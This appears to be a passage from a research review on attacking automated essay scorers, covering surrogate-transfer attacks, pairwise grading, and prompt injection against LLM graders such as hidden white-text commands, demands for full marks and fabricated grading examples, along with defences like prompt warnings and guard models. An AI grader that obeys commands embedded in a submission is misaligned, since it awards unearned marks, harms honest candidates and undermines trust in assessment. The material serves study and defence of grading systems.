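The detector's performance is poor for an exam. At the thresholds that gave the best F1, it caught 80% to 85% of the texts with a four-word phrase. Half of the test texts contained an attack, so the reported precision implies that it also flagged 23% to 44% of the unaltered texts. No exam board could investigate that many honest candidates. The detector needs no access to the target or the surrogate, so it works the same way wherever the phrase came from.

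### Why comparing two texts is harder to fool

Raina and colleagues found a better defence, which is to show the model two texts and ask which is better, instead of asking for a score, and then average over many such comparisons. When they ran the greedy search against the surrogate with this method, the best four-word phrases raised an altered text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. The attack hardly worked on the surrogate, so there was little to transfer, and it had at most a mild effect on the other models.

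One possible reason for the resistance is that the operator shows each pair in both orders. The phrase has to make the model choose the first text in one order and the second in the other, so it can't work by pushing the model towards one answer. To test this, the researchers fixed the order and repeated the search. The attack worked only slightly better, if at all, so something else must explain most of the resistance.

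The drawback is the number of model calls. Scoring N essays takes N calls, but comparing every pair in both orders takes N × (N − 1). For 1,000 essays, that is 999,000 calls instead of 1,000. An exam board could make far fewer calls by comparing each essay with a few dozen sample essays of known grade, but Raina and colleagues did not test this.

### Tests on commercial services

Attacks found on a surrogate have fooled closed commercial products, though these products did not score essays. Liu and colleagues sent altered photographs to Clarifai, an image-labelling company whose model and training data they knew nothing about. Of the photographs designed to produce a chosen wrong label, 57% misled Clarifai when the search had used one surrogate and 76% when it had used four. Clarifai returned a label close to the chosen one for only 2% and 18% respectively. The researchers judged the labels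 by eye because Clarifai's categories differed from theirs.

For text, the best evidence comes from SEP-Attack, the 2026 method by a different Liu and colleagues. They replaced words in 100 customer reviews with synonyms chosen using four surrogates. The altered reviews fooled Google's sentiment-rating service 75% of the time and Alibaba's 64% of the time. Two earlier methods that also used several surrogates succeeded less than 20% of the time on either service. Against GPT-3.5, SEP-Attack succeeded on 64% of customer reviews but only 32% of news articles.

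These rates would be lower for an exam candidate with a single attempt. Liu and colleagues allowed ten versions of each text and counted a success if any of them worked. If the versions succeeded independently, a 75% chance that at least one works would mean a 13% chance for each. The versions were similar and would tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is probably above 13%, but still below 75%. Turning a positive review negative is also a different task from raising a grade.

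None of these teams tried its attack on a commercial essay scorer, and there appears to be no public test of whether an attack found on a surrogate also works on a product such as e-rater or IntelliMetric. BABEL fooled several scorers, but its makers did not use a surrogate.

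## What changes when the scorer is a general-purpose language model?

A vendor that builds its scorer on a general-purpose language model may rent that model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. An attacker can rent the same model and no longer has to guess at the target's design. The model also receives the essay in the same stream of text as the vendor's instructions, so a student can put instructions in the essay.

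### Renting the same model as the vendor

Some companies say whose models they use. *Which 3rd party AI models does CoGrader use*, a help page by Chi for the essay-grading service CoGrader, names OpenAI's GPT models as the main ones behind the service's grades and also lists Google and Anthropic. Walsh and Ivan, of the testing company Acuity Insights, disclose that their scorer for a test of personal and professional skills uses models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Knowing the supplier doesn't reveal the exact model, though, and a vendor can switch versions at any time.

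A rented model is limited as a surrogate because the attacker can't read its weights or compute its gradients, but it is cheap to query. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) graded 781 essays by Estonian ninth-graders with several rented models. They sent each essay to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nine times, once for each criterion in the official rubric, and paid about $20 in total, or roughly 0.3 cents per grading. At that price, the 120,000 scored answers used to find the six-word phrase for the speaking test would have cost about $340.

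The attacker still lacks the vendor's rubric and instructions. How much this matters is uncertain, but Karjus and colleagues' results on twelfth-graders' essays offer a hint. When they told GPT-4.1 to grade more strictly, its average score fell by only 0.4 points out of 27. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same essays about 3 points lower than GPT-4.1, so the choice of model mattered far more than the wording. This is a single comparison on ordinary essays, not attacks. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* that models differ in how they react to grading instructions, so another model might have changed its grades more.

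An attacker may not need to know the rubric's criteria either. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 small open models as they graded answers from a Taiwanese English test. They had another model spoil one quality of good answers at a time, such as grammar, and recorded how the grader's internal numbers changed. They then pushed those numbers back toward good grammar or good vocabulary and checked the score. On an answer with spoiled grammar, the grammar push raised the score only slightly more than the vocabulary push did, with a difference of about 2% of the effect.

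If commercial models work this way, a trick that improves the model's general impression of an essay will raise its score under almost any rubric. It is far from certain that they do, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose models that had not been trained to follow instructions, while the models that vendors rent have been trained to do so.

Other vendors use a scoring model that an attacker can't rent, or limit how much a language model can affect the score. *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes the scorer for the essay in the ACT, a US college admissions test. The scorer measures 39 features of an essay and combines them with a statistical model that ACT trained on 8,862 of its own essays. The Duolingo English Test does use language models, but it divides writing into separate skills, and Huang and colleagues report that a language model's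 rating can count towards only one of them. An attacker who completely fooled the model would therefore gain only that skill's share of the score.

### Old tricks lose some of their force

Walsh and Ivan tested whether padding works on their scorer. In it, a language model checks each answer for behaviours the test is meant to measure, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a simple regression turns the findings into a score from 1 to 5. They altered 545 real answers, which averaged 54 words, and scored them again.

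| Alteration | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer appears twice | 2.82 |
| Summary of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |

Pasting the answer in twice lowered the score, whereas it had raised essay scores by almost a full point on Ravindran and Choi's DeBERTa scorer. Gemini also gave lower scores for repetition in Silveira and colleagues' study. The summary made answers 77% longer but did not raise their scores. Only the stock sentence helped, probably because it describes behaviour that the test rewards, and the gain was small.

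The result may not hold for all essay scorers. Walsh and Ivan designed their scorer to ignore writing quality, which an essay scorer can't do, and they were testing their own company's system. None of their three experiments included an essay containing commands.

### Commands inside the essay

Labels in the grading prompt can mark where the student's answer begins and ends, but the labels are also text, and nothing forces the model to grade the words between them rather than follow them as instructions. This makes prompt injection possible. Scorers that work from measured features, such as e-rater, are immune to it because they would measure the length and vocabulary of a demand for full marks as they would for any other sentence.

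Karjus and colleagues tested prompt injection on a random sample of 100 ninth-grade essays from a national trial exam. They added one sentence to the end of each essay, claiming to override the grading instructions and demanding the highest score. GPT-4.1 then graded the essays as before, using a prompt with no protection against such instructions.

The command raised every essay's score, by between 2 and 16 points out of 27 and by 6.43 on average. GPT-4.1 had given the full set of ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points on average, so if the sample was typical, the average increase was about 70% of the points still available. Grading each criterion in a separate request did not prevent this, because all nine requests contained the command.

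The researchers call this a small investigation, not a systematic analysis. They tried one command on one model and did not repeat the test with a protected prompt. They also don't propose letting the model grade alone. They read the EU's AI Act as ruling out fully automated grading of exams like these, and they expect a human grader to notice most injected commands.

A memorised template can pass as a student's own work, but a command to give the essay full marks is clearly deliberate. If a human reader sees the command, the student will probably lose far more than they could have gained. The attack is a serious threat mainly where no person reads the essay, or where the reader can't see the command.

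A student might hide a command in an uploaded document, for example as white text on a white page. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested this kind of attack on systems that review scientific papers. The added text, which human reviewers would not see, strongly influenced every system. One system spotted the manipulation in 8 of 50 cases. It received each paper as both text and page images, and the hidden words were missing from the images. Students can't hide commands this way in an exam that makes them type into a plain text box.

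### Three kinds of attack on five graders

In June 2026, Li and colleagues ran the broadest test on student work. They used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. The graders were three commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and two small open ones (Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B). Each grader received the rubric, a reference answer and the student's answer, and graded everything five times to even out random variation.

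The researchers left the student's answer unchanged and added one of three things:

- **A handwritten command.** They wrote five, including false notices that the rubric or the question had changed, a plain demand for full marks, and a request to play a lenient teacher.
- **A refined command.** A second language model wrote a command and revised it to raise the scores on practice questions.
- **Fabricated examples.** They put 32 invented grading examples before the answer, each of which awarded full marks whatever the quality. Vendors often include genuine examples to show a model how to grade, and these imitate them.

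On average across all graders, subjects and attacks, the score rose in 56.9% of cases. Both kinds of command raised fewer than 10% of Claude's scores in every subject, and they slightly lowered its scores on some of the science questions. But the fabricated examples raised between 20% and 72% of its scores, depending on the subject.

The 72% figure is for essays. The next table gives the essay results for the handwritten commands and the fabricated examples, with gains in points on a 0–3 scale.

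| Grader | Commands: essays that gained | Commands: average gain | Examples: essays that gained | Examples: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 1.3 | 92% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.9 | 82% | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 0.0 | 72% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 0.3 | 100% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 1.2 | 80% | 0.7 |

A gain of 1.3 points would lift a typical weak essay by a whole grade. Some of the success rates overstate the effect, because any rise counts as a success. The fabricated examples raised 92% of GPT-5 mini's essay scores, but by only 0.4 points on average. All the essays answered the same question, so the figures could be quite different for another essay task.

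The fabricated examples would be hard to use in an exam, because thirty-two of them are far too much to memorise or type, and a word limit would exclude them. But a student who submits homework online can paste them in.

In the earlier paper *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fooled seven open models that graded short answers and maths problems. Li, Filippov and colleagues object that this study assumes attackers can tailor each attack to the question or observe the grader's behaviour in detail, which students in an exam usually can't do.

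### The refined command as a transfer test

The refined command is the attack most similar to the surrogate attacks on older scorers. The attacking model refined the command against Gemini 3 Flash, so only the results on the other four graders test whether it transfers. The Gemini result shows what an attacker gains by renting the vendor's model, although practice and test also used the same questions, rubrics and grading prompt.

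In the subject where it worked best, the command raised 56% of Gemini's scores, 50% of Qwen3-4B's, 31% of GPT-5 mini's and 4% of Claude's. Practising on the right model therefore helped against some other models. But the command raised scores even more often on Llama 3.1, a weak model, than on Gemini, the model the attacker had practised on.

Surprisingly, the refined command usually did worse than the handwritten commands. On GPT-5 mini, it raised 28% of essay scores, compared with 99% for the handwritten ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of feedback. The method they adapted was designed to learn from a model's written replies, which often show why an attempt failed. A grader that returns only a number gives the attacking model almost none of this information, so most of its revisions are guesses.

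Surrogates are less important for prompt injection than for other attacks because an injected command exploits the ability to follow instructions, which every general-purpose model has. Raina and colleagues had to search through thousands of candidates to find a phrase that fools a trained neural scorer, but a student can write a command in a minute without testing it on anything. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the command past the vendor's defences.

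### Warnings in the grading prompt

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the prompt. Li and colleagues tried four versions. The first put markers around the student's answer and instructed the model to treat everything between them as untrusted. The second listed common manipulations and instructed the model to ignore them. The third restated, after the answer, that only the official rubric counted. The fourth combined all three.

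The warnings hardly affected honest students, whose scores changed by less than 1% of the scale on average. They also made handwritten commands less effective. Averaged over the graders and subjects, the commands raised 66% of scores without a warning and 46% with one, though with Llama 3.1 they still worked 95% of the time. The warnings did very little against the fabricated examples. Li and colleagues report a noticeable drop there too, but by their own figures the share of scores raised fell only from about two thirds to 65%.

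The position of the warning may matter. Li and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-4B, which is roughly how much weight the model gives to each part of the text as it writes its reply. A warning placed before the student's answer cut attention to an injected command by 55%, while warnings placed after the answer cut it by only 28% and 32%. The researchers suggest that an early warning works better because the model already treats the answer as untrusted when it reaches the command. But they studied only one small model, and less attention to a command does not guarantee a correct grade.

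### Filters that read the essay first

A vendor can also run each essay through a guard model, a separate program that checks for injected commands before the grader receives the text. Li and colleagues tested several, and the table shows the share of attacked answers that the best two caught, averaged over all subjects.

| Guard | Handwritten commands | Refined command | Fabricated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
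| PIGuard | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| OSS-Guard | 96% | 7% | 3% |

Both guards recognised the handwritten commands, which resemble well-known attacks that guard developers train against. OSS-Guard missed nearly everything else. The fabricated examples look like ordinary grading and contain no commands, so a guard that searches for commands has little to detect.

PIGuard did worse on essays than these averages suggest. When the grader was GPT-5 mini, PIGuard caught every handwritten command in the science answers but only 75% of those in essays. Perhaps a command is harder to spot when it makes up a small part of a long text. PIGuard also wrongly flagged about 0.6% of honest essays. At those rates, if 100 essays in 10,000 contained a command, it would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag about 60 honest ones. A person could check about 135 essays, so PIGuard is a much more practical filter than the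 perplexity detectors tried on older scorers. However, the false-alarm rate comes from only 100 different essays and could be higher in a real exam.

With PIGuard in place, the fabricated examples still raised 15% to 23% of scores, depending on the grader. The calculation assumes that the vendor can give every flagged answer the score it would have received without the attack. In practice, someone would have to remove the added text and grade the answer again.

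Li and colleagues also tried checking the grader's explanations. When an attack worked, the explanation often mentioned an updated instruction as the reason for the high score. A program can search for such phrases, but only if its developers have already seen successful attacks.

Guard models are changing quickly, and a vendor can't rely on their published scores. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates popular detectors, including PIGuard and several released in 2026. It leaves out two others because they flagged every harmless passage from the software documentation in the test, a flaw that would make a guard useless in a school.

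Another option is to have several models grade each essay, since one attack may not fool them all. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that injection attacks on language models used as judges still succeeded 39% of the time against a committee of three models and 27% against five. Those judges were not grading essays. A committee of five also costs about five times as much to run as a single model.

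### Have newer models been tested?

The five graders in Li and colleagues' study were modest models for 2026, and much stronger ones are now available commercially. There appears to be no public test of prompt injection in essays on any of these newer models. They may well be harder to fool with a plain command, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 already was. It is less clear that they would resist fabricated examples, because a grader has to learn from genuine ones.

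Work on related tasks suggests caution. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) reports on 25,000 altered submissions to six models that grade computer code. All six were vulnerable to some degree, and even the most advanced occasionally gave a grossly wrong grade.

Tests of a bare model also don't show how a product built on it would perform, and none of these studies attacked a commercial essay grader. CoGrader, for example, may add warnings, filters or checks that outsiders can't see. Someone with access to the same model can test how it responds to a command, but not whether the product would block the command first.
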